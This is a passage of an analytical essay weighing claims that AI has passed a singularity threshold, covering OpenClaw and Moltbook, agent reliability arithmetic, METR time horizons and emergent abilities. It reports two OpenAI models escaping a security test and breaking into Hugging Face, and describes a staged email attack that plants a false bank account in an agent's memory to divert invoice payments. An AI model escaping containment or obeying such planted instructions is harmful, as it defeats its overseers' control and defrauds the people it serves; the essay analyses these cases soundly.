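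It is hard to say which change that would be. People can still switch AI off, as Marcus notes, and he says in The Week that greed is the main reason we don't. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group pointed out to Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI was still able to shut down the agents that broke out of a test in July. A defender might answer that no company will stop while its rivals continue. That makes a halt unlikely but not impossible, since a treaty or a collapse in investment could change it.

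According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman told Relentless that this is a decisive period in which "the curve can go one way or another". He was talking about whether AI will lead to authoritarianism or liberty, so he may think the technology is irreversible but its political outcome is still open. Even so, his remark fits poorly with the comparison to a black hole, inside which a traveller can only go one way.

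Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but doesn't claim that the threshold has been crossed. He complains that every day is an AI's first day at the job, a serious reservation that Hassabis shares. In April, Hassabis listed continual learning, memory and reasoning among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide.

The gap doesn't necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion, since each new model could learn in training what the last one failed to retain. It matters more in business. After a year at the studio, a human bookkeeper would have a sense of which clients dispute every invoice and which are just disorganised, while an agent would have only the notes its harness had kept.

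### Handing over an outcome

For a business, the case depends on what a person can delegate. An agent is a faster tool if the studio's owner has to specify every step, but it takes the place of a worker if she can ask it to collect the money the studio is owed and come back to find the job done. She can then add workers by renting computing power instead of recruiting and training people.

Altman has made most of the points in this case, though not as a single argument. His essay describes people starting to wonder when AI can create "an entire new company", and predicts that the cost of intelligence will fall close to the cost of electricity. The Relentless episode also covered how AI increases the power of small teams, according to Küstür's *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* (2026).

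Some arithmetic shows why delegating outcomes could be a real threshold. Suppose the owner can spend 600 minutes a week supervising agents. If each job takes ten minutes of her attention, she can run 60 jobs, and if each takes one minute, she can run 600. Renting more computing power doesn't raise either number. Computing power sets the limit only when an extra job needs none of her attention.

Mistakes make that point hard to reach. If one job in 20 goes wrong and takes her an hour to fix, repairs average three minutes a job, which alone limits her to 200 jobs a week. To handle more, she must have agents that almost never fail or that fix their own failures, or else put up with the damage.

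Chess is a precedent for supervision becoming pointless. Mowshowitz recounts that, for a brief period, people working with chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but then the people stopped adding anything. However, a chess program gets a clear result at the end of every game, while many business decisions never produce one.

The electricity an agent needs appears to cost little. Altman wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. A job that needed 1,000 such queries would use 0.34 kilowatt-hours, which costs about five cents at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Agents usually process far more text at each step than an average query does, but even 100 times as much electricity would cost only about $5. The price of computing also has to cover chips and buildings, however. Altman expects it to approach the price of electricity only as the production of data centres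 becomes automated, so labour at that price depends on the most speculative step in his argument.

### Thresholds on a smooth curve

On the podcast, Altman kept to his "one smooth curve" and said that there had been no single tipping point, according to The Indian Express. He is claiming a transformation without a discontinuity, which is compatible with a threshold. A river can rise steadily and still flood a town once it passes the height of its banks. But Altman never says where the threshold is. The outcome argument is better because it uses a level that people could measure.

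The claims differ a good deal in strength. The table starts with the weakest.

| Claim | Who makes it | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| A gradual transformation is under way | Altman, in his essay | Gains that keep building up until they amount to a great change; no jump |
| AGI is close | Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities by about the end of 2029 |
| Firms can add workers by adding computing power | Implied by parts of Altman's case | Supervision that stays flat while the number of jobs multiplies |
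| We have passed a point of no return | Altman, in the phrase "event horizon" | Some named change that people can no longer reverse |
| Superintelligence has arrived | Musk | AI that far exceeds people now, across the board |

Evidence for a weak claim isn't enough to support a stronger one. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, thinks Altman may be right about a gentler singularity but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. The Riemann proof is a remarkable result for AI in mathematics, but LeCun's point about learner drivers is a fair reply to the claim that AI has surpassed people in general.

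Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes an unusually clear test that Hassabis has proposed for his own claim. The test is whether an AI given only what people knew up to 1901 could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905. It would be hard to run, because the training data must contain no later physics, but a failure would be easy to recognise.

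Musk has also given a figure, which is far more modest than his language. On 7 November he said AI could raise world output by 20% to 30%, or about $25 trillion, according to Soha's *Tỷ phú Elon Musk khẳng định AI sẽ bùng nổ quy mô*. Growiec and Prettner use the same range for an economy that no longer needs people, but as annual growth. Musk's $25 trillion appears to be a single increase. Spread over ten years, a 25% increase would add a little over two percentage points to annual growth, which would be an extraordinary boom but far short of the singularity they describe.

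## The case that this is a new interface and publicity

Critics of the threshold claim argue first that a product can look like a breakthrough even if its model is months old. They also argue that today's models lack what a singularity requires, that the people announcing one never define it, and that those people are raising money. These arguments are independent, so any one could fail without weakening the others.

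### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The best-known new product built on old models is OpenClaw, the open-source harness that Microsoft later used for Autopilot. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it and first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot. It can manage a calendar, browse the web, shop, read files, write emails and send messages through apps such as WhatsApp, according to Ma's *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (2026). OpenClaw has no model of its own. Many users ran it on Anthropic's Claude, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*.

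Steinberger added memory, a timer and access to the user's computer. OpenClaw runs on that computer, so it can open files directly. It keeps notes between sessions in plain text files, and a "heartbeat" wakes it every few hours to check for tasks. If the design studio's owner had installed it in January, it could have found the client's question about the purchase order without being asked. She would have thought it far more capable than the chatbot she used in December, even if both ran the same model.

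In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where only agents were supposed to post and people could watch. Within days, posts appeared about the agents' own consciousness, a religion called Crustafarianism and a proposal for a private language. Musk called it "just the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, but also warned of a security nightmare. According to Platformer, the screenshots that had impressed him were fake. He later called the site a "dumpster fire", as Huamani reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026).

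Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing limited registrations, and a Wiz researcher told Huamani that he had his own agent sign up a million accounts. People could also post as agents by sending the site a simple web request. Anyone on the internet could read private messages, take over any account and rewrite existing posts. Moltbook closed these holes a little over three hours after Wiz first got in touch.

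Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the heartbeat to find out who had written the posts. An agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while prompting by a person makes the intervals less regular. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

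Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. Li also traced six of the phenomena that made Moltbook famous, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

The exact percentages may be off, because OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine and a laptop that goes to sleep could make an autonomous agent look irregular. Li's second piece of evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterward, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. We would expect this if people were paying close attention to the irregular accounts.

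Regular timing doesn't prove independence either. As *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out, owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent can post on a regular schedule and still promote whatever its owner chose. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers Moltbook up to 6 October, concludes that a significant fraction of the registered agents were inactive or not autonomous.

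Some of the strange posts probably did come from models. The blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent, and it wrote much like the others. But that similarity suggests the behaviour was old. Platformer notes that copies of Claude were already known to drift into discussing consciousness when they talk to each other. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School told Huamani that models have learned from Reddit posts and from science fiction about AI, so an agent sent to a Reddit for robots will write accordingly.

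Defenders of the threshold claim can accept all this and still argue that a new arrangement of old parts can have new effects, such as OpenClaw's security problems. The programmer Simon Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and the ability to send messages in one agent. OpenClaw adds lasting memory, and the security company Palo Alto Networks says this lets an attacker deliver an instruction in harmless-looking pieces. One email might ask the studio's agent to remember a new bank account, and another, a week later, might ask it to use the latest details on all invoices. An attacker could not divert the studio's income this way through a chatbot with no memory or tools.

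Li also thinks that dismissing Moltbook as a fake misses how it differed from earlier experiments. A well-known 2023 Stanford experiment had 25 agents, while Moltbook had tens of thousands and involved real money and hostile users. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world.

This reply shows that agents matter, but it also supports much of the critics' point, because the new effects came from connections and numbers rather than from a more capable model. Finding out whether the same is true of the autumn's products requires experiments that separate the effects of the model from those of the harness.

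### Frozen weights and borrowed goals

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, argue that the models are the wrong kind of system for a singularity. Following Vinge, they say a singularity requires machines that repeatedly improve themselves and exceed human intelligence. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter write that the models were identical afterwards and had learned nothing from what they did.

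A model's weights do stay fixed in use, but Good's argument requires a machine that designs a better one. The machine doesn't have to change while it runs, just as species evolve even though no animal rewrites its genes during its life.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes one way a model can improve its successor. The model writes many maths problems with solutions, a checker throws out the wrong ones, and the rest become training data for the next model. This improves the next model without changing the first.

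Riemer and Peter accept that models generate training data, tune prompts and write code for their own harnesses. Their remaining objection is that people start and engineer every round. This is a much better argument than the one about frozen weights, because it would still hold if a company found a way to update models continuously. But human involvement is a matter of degree, and people could do less in each round. Naam, who is sceptical about an explosion, grants in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI is helping to improve itself, but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

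Riemer and Peter also say that agents have no goals of their own, because the harness has to supply the goal at every step. Jackson similarly told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face break-in was an attempt to finish a task people had set.

This matters if a singularity means that machines pursue purposes of their own. It matters much less to a business, which wants an agent to take on the firm's goals. Good's definition doesn't require independent goals either, and he hoped that his ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. The break-in also shows that giving an agent a goal may not determine how it acts, since OpenAI set the test but did not choose the method.

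Their last objection is to the word "surpass". They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, while a model is a static mathematical object between prompts. Models already outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract and fail at things any child can do, so there is no single scale for comparing the two. This is a fair criticism of Musk's announcement that superintelligence had arrived, which depends on some overall comparison. It is a weaker objection to Good's intelligence explosion, which depends only on skill at designing AI.

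### Marcus's ten tasks

Nobody can check the executives' claim without the missing definition that Marcus complains about, though the claim could still be true. He has also helped show that the two sides can agree on a standard when they want to.

In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning. A panel of judges will decide, and completing the tasks with ten completely separate systems would not count.

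| Tasks | What could settle a dispute |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film; follow a new novel | Questions about plot, motives and jokes |
| Write short biographies and obituaries; write persuasive legal briefs, all without inventions | A check of every fact and every cited case |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | The game itself |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Testing, though tests can miss bugs |
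| Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Taste |
| Make Nobel-calibre, paradigm-shifting discoveries | Expert opinion, perhaps years later |
| Translate published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | Proof software, and a comparison with the original |

The bet's standard is lower than the one Marcus applied in August 2026, when he used the list to judge whether AI matches the best humans. The bet describes four of the tasks as things ordinary adults might be expected to do, two as expert work and only four as the limit of human ability. A system could therefore pass several without being remarkable, and failing the easy ones would be more embarrassing than failing the hard ones.

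He counted "no more than two" but didn't say which. Mathematics has moved quickly since then. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of computing per question. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026).

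The translation task now looks close to done, but the bet strictly requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, which is a different test from formalising a proof that Claude helped to write. The discovery task is more debatable. It allows only "little or no human involvement", but Alpöge worked out the general approach to the Riemann proof. OpenAI's solutions answer questions that mathematicians had already asked, which may not count as shifting a paradigm.

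A generous judge could pass both, and if neither was among Marcus's original two, the count would rise to four. The video game and the code, which are also fairly easy to check, would make it six. The code is more doubtful than the game. Schlicht said he hadn't written a single line of Moltbook, and Wiz traced the whole exposure to one misconfigured database setting. Models have improved since January, but "bug-free" is a strict standard.

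The August figure may well be out of date, but Marcus's conclusion from it holds even on generous assumptions. The remaining work mostly depends on taste or on never making things up. That is a good reason to reject Musk's claim of superintelligence in all areas, but not Altman's milder claim.

### What the companies stand to gain

AI companies need a lot of money, and investors are more likely to provide it if they think a singularity is near. When Musk made his remark about Moltbook, xAI was spending about $1 billion a month more than it earned. Within days SpaceX had bought xAI for a reported $250 billion, ahead of a planned share offering that could raise as much as $50 billion, according to Platformer. SpaceX's announcement promoted data centres in orbit, and Musk's Moltbook post also said that humanity uses "much less than a billionth of the power of our Sun". OpenAI was also raising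 money that week, and Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the round might be its largest investment ever.

Anthropic was in a similar position in November, when it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion and was due to start trading on the 19th. Earlier that month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and then redacted what METR considered the report's most useful evidence. Outsiders therefore cannot check all the evidence behind the finding.

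A motive to exaggerate makes a statement less informative, but it isn't evidence that the statement is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence exists. She thinks there is an 80% chance that Musk would announce it if it existed, and a 60% chance that he would if it didn't. After his announcement, she should raise her estimate to about 13%. If she thinks he is equally likely to announce it either way, she should leave it at 10%. By Marcus's account, Musk had promised AGI by 2025, which is a reason to put the two probabilities close together.

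None of this applies to a claim that others can check. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof the day after Anthropic was due to start trading. The timing was very good for the company, but the Lean community confirmed the proof.

The companies also publish findings that hurt them. Mowshowitz's *AI #188* reports that OpenAI pulled its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model because of alignment failures, meaning it did not reliably behave as intended. Admissions of danger are ambiguous evidence because they also advertise power, and some people called the Hugging Face break-in a marketing stunt, but withdrawing a product is more convincing because it costs the company money.

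OpenAI has contradicted the grander reading of its chief executive's words. In a post that Narayanan quoted in September, it wrote that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. That statement might also serve OpenAI's interests by reassuring regulators. Anthropic, by contrast, warned in its share offering papers that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose writer works at OpenAI. The warning could attract investors, but it is more credible than a remark on a podcast because companies can face legal action for misleading investors in a prospectus.

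Critics have something to sell as well. Marcus writes books and a newsletter, and the page carrying Riemer and Peter's article advertises commissioned training courses. Dismissing arguments because of commercial motives would therefore mean dismissing both sides.

### Capability, products and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more general reason to expect no sudden change, and it doesn't depend on anyone exaggerating. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class AI with electricity and the internet as a transformative but normal technology. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates their stages of technological change with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and the spread of that tool through law firms is diffusion. Narayanan's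 slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, add a stage of adaptation after early adoption.

Each stage advances at its own pace, so people can mistake a leap in one for a leap in another. OpenClaw was a leap in products that many observers took for a leap in capability. Moltbook's registrations looked like a leap in adoption, but Wiz found that far fewer people owned the registered agents.

In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise one of their essays as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Narayanan gave the latest version of the argument in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its AI research it delegates to Claude. He listed steps that people conflate, although reaching one does not bring about the next: delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and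 an intelligence explosion.

Narayanan's main precedent is programming. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many companies have since roughly reached that level of automation, he writes, but they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects the same elsewhere, because people will keep the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. At the studio, an agent could handle every invoice while the owner still decided which late payer was worth keeping as a client. Narayanan predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause a discontinuity. He also welcomes the human bottleneck as a way to keep control.

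In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) rejects the idea that such a bottleneck must last. He has yet to hear a reason why AI could not do any particular thing people do, including managing other AIs. He argues that if AI cannot do some task, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and add the recordings to the next training run.

Narayanan's in-between work is a hard case for that method, since a company has to notice a task before it can record it. But models learned to write well from examples, without anyone specifying what good writing is. Programming should provide an early test of who is right, because AI already writes most of the code. If the bottleneck lasts, software firms will still need people for the rest of the job even as the models improve.

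## The case for fast but continuous progress

The third view of the autumn's agents is that AI has improved quickly and steadily for years, but an agent can still go from useless to useful at a particular job within months. If so, the studio's owner may notice a sudden change in what she can delegate, while a researcher testing the same models sees only continued steady improvement.

### Takeoff without a leap

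This view grew out of a dispute about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) thought an acceleration spread across the economy was more likely than a breakthrough inside a small group. His main reason was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so he expected a slightly worse AGI to come first and transform the world before the better one arrived.

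This view is called "slow takeoff", which is misleading. The blogger Raemon, in *'Slow' takeoff is a terrible term for 'maybe even faster takeoff, actually'*, had long assumed that the term meant a takeoff lasting more years, when it means one without sudden jumps. Christiano happened to expect takeoff to be both continuous and longer, which added to the confusion. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come further in the future.

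Amodei's "exponential" is a claim of the same kind. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "the exponential of the underlying technology has gone about as I expected", give or take a year or two. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every seven months, as it did in the early measurements, it grows nearly 11-fold in two years. A sudden tenfold jump would therefore still fall within his margin. Continuous progress can also go far. Amodei thinks "the end of the exponential" is near. He means the point where AI gets top marks on every test pegged to human ability, according to SmarterX's *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"*.

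The evaluator METR reached a similar view in its late 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, writing that "agents improve somewhat smoothly" and finding the new model on trend. It could not rule out a break from the trend caused by a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power, and it had been making projections for only about eight months. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the post, and a finding of low risk suited the company.

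### One step and a hundred steps

Suppose the studio's agent needs 100 steps to collect a month's overdue bills, and a single mistake ruins the job. If each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. When p is 99%, the agent finishes 37% of its jobs, the rate mentioned earlier. It finishes 61% when p is 99.5% and 90% when p is 99.9%. Someone watching single steps would barely notice mistakes falling from one in 100 to one in 1,000, but the owner would see a job that usually failed become one that usually works.

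Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the equation round to find H, the number of steps that an agent can complete with success rate s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, H is 69 steps when p is 99%, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job an agent can complete at that success rate. If the error rate started at 1% and halved every year, the horizon would roughly double every year, but the yearly gain in accuracy would shrink from half a percentage point to a quarter and then to an eighth. On a test made up of short questions, progress would therefore appear to be slowing to a stop.

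### When an agent starts to pay

How reliable an agent has to be depends on what its failures cost. Let V be the value of a finished job, L the loss from a failed one, and c the cost of running the agent, which the owner pays either way. If the job succeeds with probability p_task, the average result is

p_task × V − (1 − p_task) × L − c

and this is above zero when

p_task > (L + c)/(V + L)

The right-hand side is the adoption threshold, the reliability at which handing over the job starts to pay. Suppose a finished job saves the owner $100 of work, a botched one costs her $400 in apologies and lost goodwill, and the agent costs $5 to run. The threshold is then 405/500, or 81%. The table applies the same values to a short job and a long one.

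| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps | Average result | Success over 100 steps | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | +$4 | 37% | −$222 |
| 99.5% | 90% | +$47 | 61% | −$102 |
| 99.8% | 96% | +$75 | 82% | +$4 |
| 99.9% | 98% | +$85 | 90% | +$47 |

Between 99.5% and 99.8%, the average result of the 100-step job goes from a $102 loss to a $4 gain. That change is smooth, but an owner's decision about whether to use the agent can flip when the average passes zero. If she tried it in spring and again in autumn, she could reasonably say that it had suddenly started to work. Because $4 a job is a small gain, the threshold would explain a rush of new customers better than an economic boom.

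The loss from a failure, L, affects the threshold far more than the agent's price does. If the owner will read a draft anyway, a bad one costs her almost nothing, and with L at zero the threshold falls to 5%. With L at $4,000, as it might be for a tax filing, the threshold is nearly 98%. Doubling the agent's running cost raises the threshold only from 81% to 82%.

This calculation also assumes that nobody would otherwise do the job. If a bookkeeper would do it without fail for $60, the agent has to beat a profit of $40, and the threshold rises to 89%. An agent at 99.8% per step falls short of that, and one at 99.9% barely meets it.

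The 100-step job seems to conflict with Christiano's argument. He expects a slightly worse AI to be nearly as useful as a better one, but an agent that is slightly worse at each step loses money on that job. The two ideas are compatible only because jobs differ. At 99% reliability per step, agents are already profitable on the 20-step job. In an economy with jobs of every length and risk, agents would become profitable at one job after another, and total use would rise gradually.

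Agents' progress in some kinds of work could be years behind their progress in others. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. If time horizons double every seven months, visual computer use would be three to four years behind software. Agents would become useful to most firms at once only if many thresholds were close together or some shared obstacle, such as reluctance to grant permissions, disappeared everywhere.

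### Ord's half-life

Nobody has a count of steps for most office work. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time that a skilled person would take instead. In his model, an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of that time, however far it has already got. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. The success rate on a task of length t is

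S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. It behaves like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by carrying on into Tuesday. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has a 25% chance of getting through both.

The model predicts the horizon at any success rate from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. With a seven-month doubling time, Ord estimated that agents would manage a given length of task at 80% reliability about a year after they managed it at 50%, and at 99% about four years after. The studio's owner, with her 81% threshold, could expect to wait about a year after news reports of a 50% horizon long enough for her work.

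When Ord wrote, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, and the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons matched his prediction within the margin of error. Later models fit less well. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. All the figures below come from METR's original set of tasks.

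| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if the half-life model held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 26 min | 5.3 | 44 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 min | about 30 min | about 5.4 | 52 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 93 min |

The measurements are rough. The original set had 14 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR (2026) has since raised the number to 31. Error bars have typically been a factor of two in each direction, and wider for Opus 4.5. But even if Opus 4.5's true 50% horizon were half the reported figure, the ratio would be above five. All four models miss in the same direction, but they were tested on many of the same tasks, so their results are not independent.

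Opus 4.5's high ratio means that its success rate on long tasks is better than the half-life model predicts from its record on short ones. So the half-life model's assumption that every minute of every task carries the same independent risk of failure is wrong somewhere. One possibility is that agents catch and repair their own mistakes, or that an agent that gets through the early stages has probably understood the task. Either would make the risk per minute fall as the work goes on. People seem to show this pattern. They succeeded on about half of METR's tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant risk would imply a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%.

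In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull. Its shape parameter, k, equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is lower if the hazard falls during the task. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, while people had a k of 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but their k was no closer to the human figure. Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had a k similar to the others'. A k of 0.6 gives a ratio of about 6.6, well short of 11.

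Ord had already raised another explanation in a 2025 footnote, which is that some tasks may be harder for agents than others that take a person just as long. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. The hazard is constant within each task, and the agent never recovers from a mistake. Yet over the whole set, its 50% horizon is 118 minutes and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, a ratio of more than five.

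Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve alone cannot separate these explanations. For the type of curve that METR fits, when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the explanations. If an agent had a 50% chance on every task of some length, two runs of the same task would both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always completed half of the tasks and always failed the rest, both runs would succeed half of the time.

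The second case is closer to what happens. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, whom Zhao cites, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same result every time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. In a reanalysis, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls during a task. For five leading models in the older data, the reanalysis suggests a rising hazard, but only under assumptions that the data can't confirm. The same pattern could arise if tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

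The 11-fold gap is therefore good evidence that errors are not uniform and independent, but poor evidence that agents recover from their mistakes. To test whether they do, researchers would have to run agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, ideally with some planted errors.

Failures that depend on the type of job are better for a business than random ones. An agent that succeeds at random on 60% of jobs loses the owner about $105 per job. If it always succeeds at the same 60% and she learns which jobs those are, she can give it only those and make $95 on each. But retrying the others would waste money.

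Work that needs 99% reliability is much harder to plan for. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". On the continuous view, agents will become useful for such work at some point on a steady trend, but the data aren't yet good enough to predict when.

### A test with nothing but steps

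Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed tasks by making every step equally hard. They gave models a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, so any errors were in execution.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model that kept up 99% accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. To find out why accuracy dropped, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the model's context with invented ones, some of them wrong. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the text. It fell further as they planted more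 errors. Models had learned in training to continue a text in the way it was already going, so they seem to make more mistakes when the text is already full of them.

These errors are not independent, and they raise the hazard. Larger models showed the effect too, but it disappeared in "thinking" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If half of all attempts succeed at those lengths, the equation above gives per-step accuracies of 99.97% for GPT-5 and 99.84% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A difference of 0.13 percentage points would then be enough for one model to go about five times as far as the other.

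One result from the same experiment counts against the continuous view. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps, while R1, the thinking version of that model, managed more than 100. That increase of at least 25-fold on this task came from a change of method. A defender could answer that adding up numbers is a narrow skill, and that a broad measure can rise smoothly because it averages over many such jumps at different times. That seems right, but it means that a smooth overall trend doesn't rule out a jump in the one skill a business needs.

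### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

Researchers had an earlier version of this argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Arithmetic was a standard example. As models grew, scores stayed near zero and then rose sharply, and nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models.

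A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, attributed the sudden jumps to the scoring. A test that counts an answer as right only if all five digits are right is another case of p^n. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by counting wrong digits, the sudden rise became gradual. With many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the strict rule. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also made image models look emergent by choosing a suitable cut-off.

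Schaeffer and colleagues said they weren't ruling out real emergence, and later work has found some. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, during training. Scores on two exams began to climb only once the loss had fallen below a certain level, under both graded and right-or-wrong scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in their random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly, even under a continuous measure of error. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all.

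The other objection is that real-world outcomes are often all-or-nothing too. A payment fails if one digit of the account number is wrong, even if the rest are right. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), argues that "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric, not its linear cousin". Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this possibility, since they knew of no research on whether human judgement has thresholds.

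People who believe in continuous progress can accept the objection, because the adoption threshold is itself an all-or-nothing rule. They can still claim that a smooth measure gives warning of a sudden change. But the DeepMind plan also casts doubt on this claim, because researchers may recognise the right smooth measure only after the ability has appeared, and it isn't clear that they can predict the ability from it.

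Step accuracy could provide that warning, but only if someone records it. On a 1,000-step job, an agent with 99% accuracy per step succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.5% it succeeds 0.7% of the time, at 99.8% about 14%, and at 99.9% about 37%. A firm that recorded only whether each job succeeded would still see almost nothing but failure after the error rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, while a firm that logged where each attempt went wrong would see the improvement from the start.

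## Whether capability measurements show a jump

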